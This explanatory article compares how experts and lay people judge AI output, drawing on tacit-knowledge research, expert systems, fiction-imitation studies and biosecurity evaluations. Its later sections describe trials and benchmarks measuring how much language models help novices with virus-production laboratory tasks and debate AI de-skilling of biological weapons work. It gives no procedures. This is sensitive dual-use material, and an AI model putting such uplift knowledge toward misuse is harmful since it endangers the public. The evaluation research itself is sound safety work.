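# Expert and Lay Judgments of AI: Capabilities, Risks and the Role of Domain Expertise

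## What an expert is, and what is being judged

People who know a field and people who do not often disagree about the quality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, what the system can do, and the risks it carries. Researchers have studied these differences in fiction writing, medicine, mathematics and other fields. The differences matter in practice because developers train and test AI systems partly on human opinions of their output, so they have to decide whose opinions to collect.

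Suppose a woman who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis has just been prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic, for a bladder infection. She gives a chatbot the names of both drugs and asks how to take the new tablets. It answers with a neat half page that covers the dose and what to do about a missed tablet, and tells her to drink plenty of water and finish the course. Her son finds it clearer than the leaflet in the box. Every sentence is true, but a pharmacist would reject the answer because it leaves out that the two drugs together can suppress the bone marrow.

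The son correctly judged surface quality, meaning the features of an output that anyone can see, such as fluency, order, length and confident tone. The pharmacist checked the page against information it did not contain and found a hidden failure, meaning an error that matters to the task and that a careful reader without her training would miss.

### The people doing the judging

The pharmacist is a domain expert because she has long practical experience in the field where the chatbot is used. The engineer who trained the chatbot is an AI specialist, and may know why it favours short, tidy answers but know nothing about methotrexate. A forecaster assigns probabilities to future events and records how they turn out. A superforecaster is a forecaster whose measured record is unusually good across many subjects. A forecaster might give a sound estimate of how many pharmacies will use chatbots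 in 2030 without being able to read a prescription.

Heavy users of AI know about the tool and its typical output more than about any particular field. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can accurately detect machine-written text (cited in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*). Recognizing a machine's style is a different skill from noticing that an answer has left out a drug interaction.

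The son is a lay assessor, a person who judges without training in the relevant field. The pharmacist is also a lay assessor when the chatbot's output is a lease or a sonnet. The "experts" in a headline that begins "Experts warn" could be any of these people except the son.

### Talking about a field and working in it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) draw a finer distinction, between three levels of expertise, from their experience of studying scientists. A sociologist arriving at a physics laboratory for the first time has no expertise, and so cannot even study the laboratory properly. With time, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists about their work. The physicists have contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work.

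A person can be an expert without formal qualifications. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells, government scientists advised the local sheep farmers but were reluctant to take advice from them. The farmers knew how sheep graze those hills and how rainwater behaves there. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts, with more expertise than the scientists in some respects. In their account, the farmers had little effect on the outcome because they lacked interactional expertise in the scientists' language and nobody translated for them.

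Collins tested the middle level on himself. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists but could not do a calculation in the subject. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a gravitational-wave physicist, then sent the unsigned answers to nine others. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In 2015 he ran a larger version with eight questions. Several groups answered them, and several groups scored the answers out of 32 for how well the writer seemed to know the subject.

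| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The groups are tiny, so the exact marks deserve little weight. But the specialists' marks distinguish people who know the field from people who do not, while the marks in the last column hardly vary. A lay assessor reading a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as those two social scientists.

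The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and went to their seminars, but they still scored about as low as the social scientists. Collins later asked two physicists from more distant specialisms to mark the answers, and on average they did poorly at telling the groups apart. These results fit Collins and Evans's 2002 argument that scientists have no special authority over technical decisions outside their own specialism.

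### Four different questions about AI

"Is the AI any good?" combines at least four questions, and the pharmacist can answer only one of them from the page in her hand.

The pharmacist can judge whether this output is good, but one output isn't enough to judge whether the system is capable. The same chatbot might well describe the drug interaction correctly if she asked about it directly, or if she asked the original question ten more times. Whether it will help or replace pharmacists depends on prices, liability, how long checking takes and what customers will accept. A chatbot that often leaves things out could still save her an hour a day, and a better one could save her no time if she had to verify every line. Whether AI is dangerous may depend on things she never sees at work, such as what the system does when someone asks it for help with a poison.

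Chakrabarty and colleagues provide a real example of an answer that failed to carry over. They asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three AI models, to write short passages in the style of famous authors. Readers then compared the results without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and sample passages to go on, readers trained in those programmes picked the AI passage for quality roughly 27% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. The trained readers now picked the AI passage 58% of the time. They would mostly have agreed with a novelist who called the earlier passages poor, but that novelist would have been wrong to conclude that a model like GPT-4o could not write passages that trained readers prefer.

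The 58% figure is also not enough to establish what will happen to novelists. The passages were at most 450 words long, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a blind test cannot show how readers would choose if they knew a machine had written the text.

A vivid demonstration can make a technology look safer or more dangerous than it is. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers watched the flask survive. The board's chairman told them that if this did not convince them, nothing would. The same year, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel additive meant to limit fires. Fire destroyed most of the aircraft, and newspapers declared the additive a failure. Collins and Evans use both as cases where members of the public had too little expertise to contribute, however clearly they could see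 what happened. Each crash was a single result, like one output from an AI system, whereas a claim about safety also covers crashes that were never staged.

### Why fluent text is cheap

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the words so far, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities come from training. Developers run the program over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*). At each step they adjust its internal numbers to make the fragment that came next in the text slightly more probable. Further training, on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, turns the program into a chatbot that follows instructions.

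This process most reliably produces grammatical, well-organised prose, because nearly all the training text contains it. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost of 100,000 words of raw machine text at $3, compared with the $25,000 their writers would earn for a novel of that length. The $3 doesn't include the steering and editing that a publishable book would need.

People usually have to learn something about drugs before they can write a confident page on drug interactions, so readers reasonably take good prose as weak evidence of knowledge. It is even weaker evidence when a language model wrote it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, observes that systems such as ChatGPT produce fabrications as fluently as facts. Later models may fabricate less often, but readers still can't tell from the prose when they do.

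Before AI, specialists could get around this problem by judging the author. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had long been disputed, published a paper reporting fresh evidence for them. Collins writes that to an outsider the paper looks like a potential Nobel-winning contribution. When he asked people in the field about it, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had sunk too low. This shortcut is much less useful with a chatbot, because the same system writes both the sound pages and the bad ones.

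Developers therefore also test systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a medical benchmark has 200 questions and a model's answers match the answer key on 180, it scores 90%. That score is evidence of the model's capability on questions of that type, but little evidence of what it would leave out when a patient asks something vaguer. The answer key can also contain mistakes. If ten entries were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

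### Three measuring tools

In a blind pairwise comparison, a reader sees two unlabeled passages in random order, one by a person and one by a machine, and has to choose the better one. Hiding the source keeps opinions about AI out of the choice. Asking for a choice instead of a mark also avoids the problem that some people mark harshly, as Collins found he did. Suppose readers prefer the machine's passage in 60 out of 100 pairs. Random guessing would give a number between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so 60 is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. The method doesn't measure how large the difference in quality was, or whether either passage was good.

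Studies often report such results as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. *What are the odds you will read this article?* (Hrabač and Trkulja, 2019) uses the example of a die, where the odds of rolling a six are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.2. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60% of lay readers and 30% of novelists choose the machine's passage, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 3.5, although the lay readers' percentage is only twice the novelists'.

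Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios that divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. When trained readers judged how well fine-tuned models caught an author's style, the ratio was 8.16, which means the AI passage won 74% of the time, or nearly three to one rather than eight to one. For the quality of the earlier AI passages, the ratio of 0.13 is equivalent to the 27% mentioned above, and the ratio of 1.82 among college-educated general readers means that they chose the AI passage about 57% of the time.

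Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains chance agreement by imagining observers who toss coins instead of examining the patient. Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the machine half the time, chance alone would produce 50 agreements, so kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. If each picks the machine 80 times out of 100, chance agreement rises to 68, and kappa for the same 70 agreements is only 0.06. Fleiss' kappa is a version of the measure for more than two raters. A common scale labels values up to 0.20 "slight" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the bands are arbitrary.

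Fleiss' kappa for the quality of the earlier AI passages was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers leaned towards AI on average, but two of them picked at random would agree little more often than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this low agreement and attributed it to diverse tastes.

### When the expert is the yardstick

A high kappa shows that raters agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. To find out whether they are right, a study needs ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome established independently of the people being evaluated. The pharmacist's judgment can be checked against whether blood counts fall, and forecasts can be checked when the date arrives. Literary quality has no such ground truth. The trained readers who preferred the human passages were the same 28 people who had written them, although none judged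 their own. They may have noticed something that the general readers missed, or they may have picked up a shared taste in similar writing programmes, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

Many benchmarks still rely on expert judgment, because specialists wrote the answer key. Collins's game does too, since the physicists' marks decide who counts as knowing physics. On one question, about why a detector should go underground, Collins was sure that the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct about ten years earlier but the field had since changed its mind, so newer expert opinion settled the question.

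Some sociologists conclude that nobody can say who the experts in a dispute were until it is over. Collins and Evans call this problem the expert's regress. They reply that public decisions have to be made before scientists agree, so somebody has to choose the experts in advance, and that the choice should be based on experience in the relevant specialism.

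## Tacit knowledge: what practitioners know but cannot write down

Experience in a specialism matters more because practitioners cannot write down everything they learn from it. Tacit knowledge is the part they use but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, named the idea and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd of thousands, but few could describe her well enough for a stranger to do it. Polanyi noted that police helped witnesses convey faces they had been unable to describe by showing them many pictures of noses and mouths and asking which came closest, although the witnesses still couldn't say how they compared the pictures with their memories.

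Tacit knowledge is relevant to AI because language models learn mostly from text. If part of a virologist's skill is never written down, a system could learn to write like a virologist without acquiring that part, and a reader might not notice what was missing.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the first gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building the laser spread. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed people at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

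Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Even a visit was often not enough, and visitors who failed after returning home had to call again. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

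The lasers were hard to copy partly because the people with working ones did not know which features mattered. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other, an American laboratory, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

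Some of the silence was deliberate, because university physicists worried that bigger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead of them. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one physicist said that he had always told the truth, though not the whole truth. This looked like openness, but visitors couldn't ask about a part whose importance they didn't suspect.

Collins allows that somebody working only from papers could have reinvented the laser. The early articles were also a poor test of how much a paper can convey, because their authors mainly wanted to establish that they had got there first. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group following it began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from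 a different material. The same difficulty has come up elsewhere in physics. Collins (2001) partly blames missing know-how for the long delay before Western laboratories could match a Russian group's measurements on sapphire.

### Why it stays unwritten

Anybody could have written "banister rail will do" in a letter, but nobody knows how to write down a friend's face. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it unwritten.

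Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize what others need to hear. Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind, and that people can make it explicit a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as when someone rides a bicycle without being able to explain how. Collins thinks science can explain this kind too, at least in principle. Engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita encountered it in 1985, when they could not get a bread machine to knead dough properly. Team member Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the machine did something similar. Tanaka could describe the movement in two words once she had seen it, but someone who read those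 words would still need practice to knead that way.

Collective tacit knowledge is a sense of what a community accepts, and people acquire it by living in that community. A martial artist could beat an opponent by hitting him with a baseball bat, but other martial artists wouldn't accept that as a legitimate move. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but in Collins's view it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He can't foresee how anyone would make collective tacit knowledge explicit, though he allows that someone may one day do so.

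He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with knowledgeable people to acquire any of them. They are likely to differ a good deal for a language model. If one physicist mentions the banister rail in print, a model can learn about it. A model can also learn a description of how cyclists balance, but reading that description won't teach its user to ride. Collective knowledge is the hardest to judge, because a community shows what it accepts partly through what its members write.

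### The expert systems of the 1980s

AI researchers first ran into the problem when they built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for identifying the bacteria behind a severe infection and choosing antibiotics. Each rule had the form "if these findings are present, then there is evidence of this strength for that organism". To get the rules, engineers interviewed physicians, wrote down what they said, ran the program on a case and showed them the result. When a physician saw a mistake and thought of an exception, the engineers added another rule.

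Companies bought many such systems in the 1980s, and the interviews were the slow part of building them. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the approach, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Faster computers did not help, because the delay came from getting experts to say what they knew.

Feigenbaum thought that the rules were still in experts' minds, even if the experts were no longer aware of them. A child learning to tie her shoes has to think about each step. An adult does it without thinking but, in his view, still follows the steps, so patient questioning should recover them.

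In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that experts mostly stop relying on rules. Many AI researchers regarded Hubert as a hostile outsider. The brothers described five stages of skill, using driving as one example. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, having learned from examples how it should sound. A competent driver has too many things to attend to, so he chooses a goal, such as getting there quickly, and uses it to judge what matters. A proficient driver feels at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast, then works out whether to brake or just lift his foot off the accelerator. An expert brakes or lifts his foot without deliberating.

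On this account, an expert who has to state his rules will fall back on the ones he learned as a beginner. A program built from those rules should become competent and then stop improving, no matter how many interviews the engineers hold.

The Dreyfuses' evidence included an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard about once a second, and still more than held his own. If he had been consciously applying rules of strategy, the arithmetic should have interfered with his play. But the experiment tested only one player, and masters do calculate a great deal in slow games. It also can't rule out Feigenbaum's explanation that Kaplan applied his rules without being aware of them.

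MYCIN's record poses a problem for the Dreyfuses' argument. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists in meningitis judged treatment recommendations for ten patients without knowing who or what had made them. They found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. Several hundred written rules were enough to match specialists on that narrow question. But a person first had to examine the patient and decide what to type in, so MYCIN never did the part of the job that relies most on looking and touching.

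The Dreyfuses' argument also has much less force against programs that learn from examples, because nobody has to state rules for them. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they wrote that neural networks might succeed where rules had failed. But they doubted that a network would generalize from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

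### An argument against trusting the text

People who doubt that language models are as capable as they seem often rely on an argument like this one:

1. Skilled work draws on tacit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge is not in texts.
3. A system that learned from texts therefore lacks it.
4. So people who judge the system by the text it produces will overrate its competence.

Plenty of evidence, from the laser builders to the Matsushita baker, supports the claim that skilled work depends on tacit knowledge. That evidence doesn't establish how much of a given job depends on it, and MYCIN suggests the share is sometimes smaller than specialists would like to think.

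A text can display tacit knowledge without stating it. English speakers say "a lovely little old French clock", not "a French old little lovely clock", but few could state the rule for ordering the adjectives. A language model can still learn the order because millions of sentences follow it. The same applies, at least to some extent, to a novelist's ear for rhythm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study picked up authors' styles from their books without anyone giving it rules.

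The laser papers showed much less of their writers' skill than novels do. A novel is what the novelist makes, so anything she knows about making novels may show in it. A physicist builds a laser and then writes a short report that leaves out the filing, the failed versions and the telephone calls. The claim that tacit knowledge is missing from the texts is roughly right for crafts like laser building.

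An AI system may learn what practitioners cannot write down, because developers can train it on more than text. Programs trained on labelled photographs now recognize faces, which was Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, without anyone having to explain how strong players choose their moves. In 2016 it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Developers train many language models on images as well as text.

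The best evidence that a text-based system can pick up habits and pass them on comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 workers who answered customers' technical questions by text chat. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on earlier conversations, giving extra weight to what the most successful workers did. The assistant increased the number of problems workers resolved per hour by about 15% on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, and their wording became more like that of the best workers. The most experienced workers gained very little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still performed better than they had before its introduction, which suggests that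 they had learned from it.

Engineers did not have to interview the best workers about their rules, so the bottleneck of the 1980s did not arise. But the whole job took place in typed chat, so, unlike in most crafts, the record included everything a skilled worker did for a customer and whether it had worked.

Even if a system lacks tacit knowledge, its output may be as good as it looks, because many tasks don't require any. Some hidden failures also have other causes. The drug interaction that the chatbot left out is in standard reference books, though the pharmacist may have learned from practice to look for it.

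The conclusion about overrating is therefore weakest where the text is itself the finished work, and strongest where the text is only a means to manual work that practitioners have had little reason to describe in writing.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins passed the imitation game with interactional expertise alone, so a written test of that kind can't show whether someone can do the work. A language model that satisfies a panel of physicists has likewise demonstrated interactional expertise, but it might or might not be able to do the work.

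In some fields, language models clearly have more than interactional expertise. They can do many calculations that Collins could not, and they write programs that run. When a programmer's job is to produce code, a system that produces correct code is doing some of that job, whether or not it also talks well about programming.

In other respects, a model may have less to learn from than Collins had. He learned the physicists' language through years of conversation, in which people mentioned things they would not publish. That was how he learned that physicists were ignoring Joe Weber's 1996 paper. A model trained on the journals would have had the paper, and perhaps its lack of citations, but not those conversations. Collins has since published the story, so a later model can learn it. Much relational knowledge could reach language models this way if people write it up.

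The difference between talking and doing should be easiest to see in experimental science, because an experiment works or fails regardless of how well anyone describes it.

### Virologists' questions

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 was an attempt to measure practical laboratory knowledge with written questions. It has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. Researchers from the Center and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, did most of the work, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped. They aimed for questions that a web search would not answer, reasoning that these would require tacit knowledge.

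OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% of the questions right, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 still did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. All but one of the leading models tested beat the virologists' average.

These results suggest that models do learn some practical knowledge. But a question with an answer key can only test knowledge that someone has put into words. In Collins's terms, the test mostly covers relational tacit knowledge, which the virologists made explicit when they wrote the questions.

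The human score also suggests that the test cannot be measuring the ability to do virology. Practicing virologists answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, while models, which have never done laboratory work, scored nearly twice as high. One plausible explanation is that models have read about problems in thousands of laboratories, whereas each virologist has detailed knowledge of the problems in only a few.

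Developers still use the test with that limit in mind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from November 2026, describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The report counts 279 questions and leaves out 172 because they require images. Beam's score therefore excludes the questions closest to looking at something in a laboratory and judging what is wrong.

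### Beginners at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how people perform when they have to do the laboratory work themselves. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and four hours of general advice on using language models.

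The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks out of the five.

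| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The trial did not detect that language models helped people finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on the core tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

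There are also signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), although the difference in the full sample fell just short of statistical significance. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a disadvantage, to 2.62 times.

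Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group came to think that the models were helping them less, while those in the internet group, who could not use the models, became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. This would be expected if part of the difficulty was somatic, since a video can show how to hold something in a way that a paragraph can't.

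Tacit knowledge leaves much unexplained, though. In one of the core tasks, the models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences and materials. These were mistakes in written information that could be checked, but the beginners could not recognize them. The cell culture result even counts against the usual view of tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI.

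The participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have. For example, four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so it isn't obvious that heavier use would have changed the result.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reports that the result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters. He considers it informative but warns against treating a trial as conclusive, because beginners may learn to use AI better and other people may build tools on top of the models. A benchmark score measures what a model can answer when specialists ask the questions. Because a trial like this one measures what a beginner can get out of the model, its result could differ from the benchmark's even if the model's knowledge were complete.

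### Does it still limit misuse?

Many people have assumed that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from biological weapons, since instructions alone would not let an amateur make one. Specialists disagree about whether this was ever true and whether AI has changed it.

Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, thinks the barrier is still high. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a weapon that a Soviet institute designed and sent to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, with extensive instructions. The staff could not produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and its version still differed slightly from the original.

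In her view, AI gives people better instructions, but instructions were never the main obstacle. A beginner can't tell whether the advice is right, and even correct advice has to fit the local equipment and conditions. She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that somebody could write down. Some of it belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Making a biological agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and each later stage needs other skills. Kathleen Vogel had made a similar argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), a book on how American analysts assess these threats.

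The Soviet staff were state-backed professionals, so their failure is strong evidence that documents are not always enough. However, they were trying to produce a weapon at a factory, and an attacker with smaller ambitions might need less. Unlike the documents they had, a model can answer questions, and learners can acquire some relational knowledge by asking.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. In an earlier version, they call it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires skills that people can't easily put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. They conclude that a language model can describe most of what mattered for his success and for similar projects. They then questioned three models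 from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged their guidance accurate.

Their case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed, and chemistry may be more forgiving than work with living material. The laser papers suggest an objection to the conversations with the models. Specialists judged the guidance good, but the paper's only evidence that it would work for an amateur is the dialogues themselves, which no amateur tried to follow in a laboratory.

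The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some evidence for each side. Most beginners failed at the core tasks with or without AI, despite having good equipment, plenty of time and access to almost everything on the internet, which is close to what Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. But nine of the 153 completed the core tasks without a teacher, so the barrier is not absolute, and many more managed the task that people had thought required a mentor. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

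Newer evidence is patchy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Because all the work took place on a computer, the study can show how much AI helps with the part of biology that people do in writing, but even a very large benefit there would be compatible with no benefit in hands-on laboratory work.

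Nobody seems to have published a trial like Hong and colleagues' using 2026 models. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Its result describes the systems of mid-2025 and doesn't show what a beginner could do with a current one.

The article *Bio hazards* gives a second-hand account of tests in which Anthropic's recent models helped biologists with doctorates to plan difficult experiments. These biologists worked much faster than those who had only the internet, and their plans were better. Every plan still contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. Because Anthropic was testing its own models, the results deserve less weight than the trial, but they suggest that the newer systems had not removed the need to try things out in a laboratory.

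## Judging quality: trained writers and general readers

Fiction has no objective test of quality, unlike a lab experiment in which cells either live or die. People who want to know whether an AI has written a good page therefore have to ask readers and decide which readers to believe.

Some readers have more discernment than others: they see differences in quality that others miss. Suppose an editor notices the word "ostensibly" in a story narrated by a six-year-old, and her brother reads the same page and doesn't object. If she shows him the word and he agrees that it spoils the page, she had seen something he missed. If he says he noticed it and found it funny, they differ only in taste. Judging quality is also different from detecting machine text, and someone could be very good at detection but have no idea whether a story was worth reading.

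A blind comparison records which passage a reader picked, but not why. A reader who picks the human-written passage might have seen a flaw in the machine-written one, might just like that kind of prose, or might have recognized a machine's style and marked it down.

### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 well-known authors, from Ernest Hemingway and Virginia Woolf to Han Kang and Sally Rooney, and had three writers imitate each one. Of the 28 writers who took part, 27 had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. Writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. These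 models date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, split them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained the copy to turn each description back into the author's own words. Given a description of a scene it had not trained on, the copy would write the scene in something like the author's style. The median cost was $81 per author, and the imitations were no better for authors with more books to train on.

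The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. They judged quality from the pair alone. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| | Quality, prompting alone | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompting alone | Style, fine-tuned |
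|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

When the AI was only prompted, trained writers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, but general readers favoured them by a wider margin, and the difference was statistically significant.

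This result is too narrow to show that AI now writes better than trained writers. It rests on 30 fine-tuned passages, one for each imitated author. The writers were paid to imitate someone else, and good novelists may be poor mimics. They had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered, while the model had trained on everything the imitated author had published. The experiment fairly tests whether a cheap program can produce a short imitation that people prefer, but it is a poor test of how the program would compare with these writers' own best work.

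### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same experiment, with the same writers and passages but a smaller group of 131 general readers, so the two papers do not confirm each other independently. Three trained readers or five general readers voted on each pair. The majority of trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, compared with 73% of individual choices in the larger study. A higher figure is expected because majority voting amplifies a preference that individual readers already share.

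After fine-tuning, a majority of trained readers chose the AI passage in 62% of pairs, and a majority of general readers did so in 69%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups, but the larger study did. The smaller study had only 90 pairs and could easily have missed a real difference, so the larger study is more reliable on this question.

Their paper is more useful for the explanations readers had to write. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed, seemed organized or were easy to follow. When they mentioned feeling, they tended to call a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote more, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and quoted more lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence rhythm, and criticized overwriting.

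Some of these disagreements look like differences in taste. In one pair, both readers noticed the second passage's voice, but the trained reader admired its odd, very online narrator, while the general reader found its conversational manner hard to follow and preferred the plainer first passage. Another general reader complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, though such sentences are characteristic of his style.

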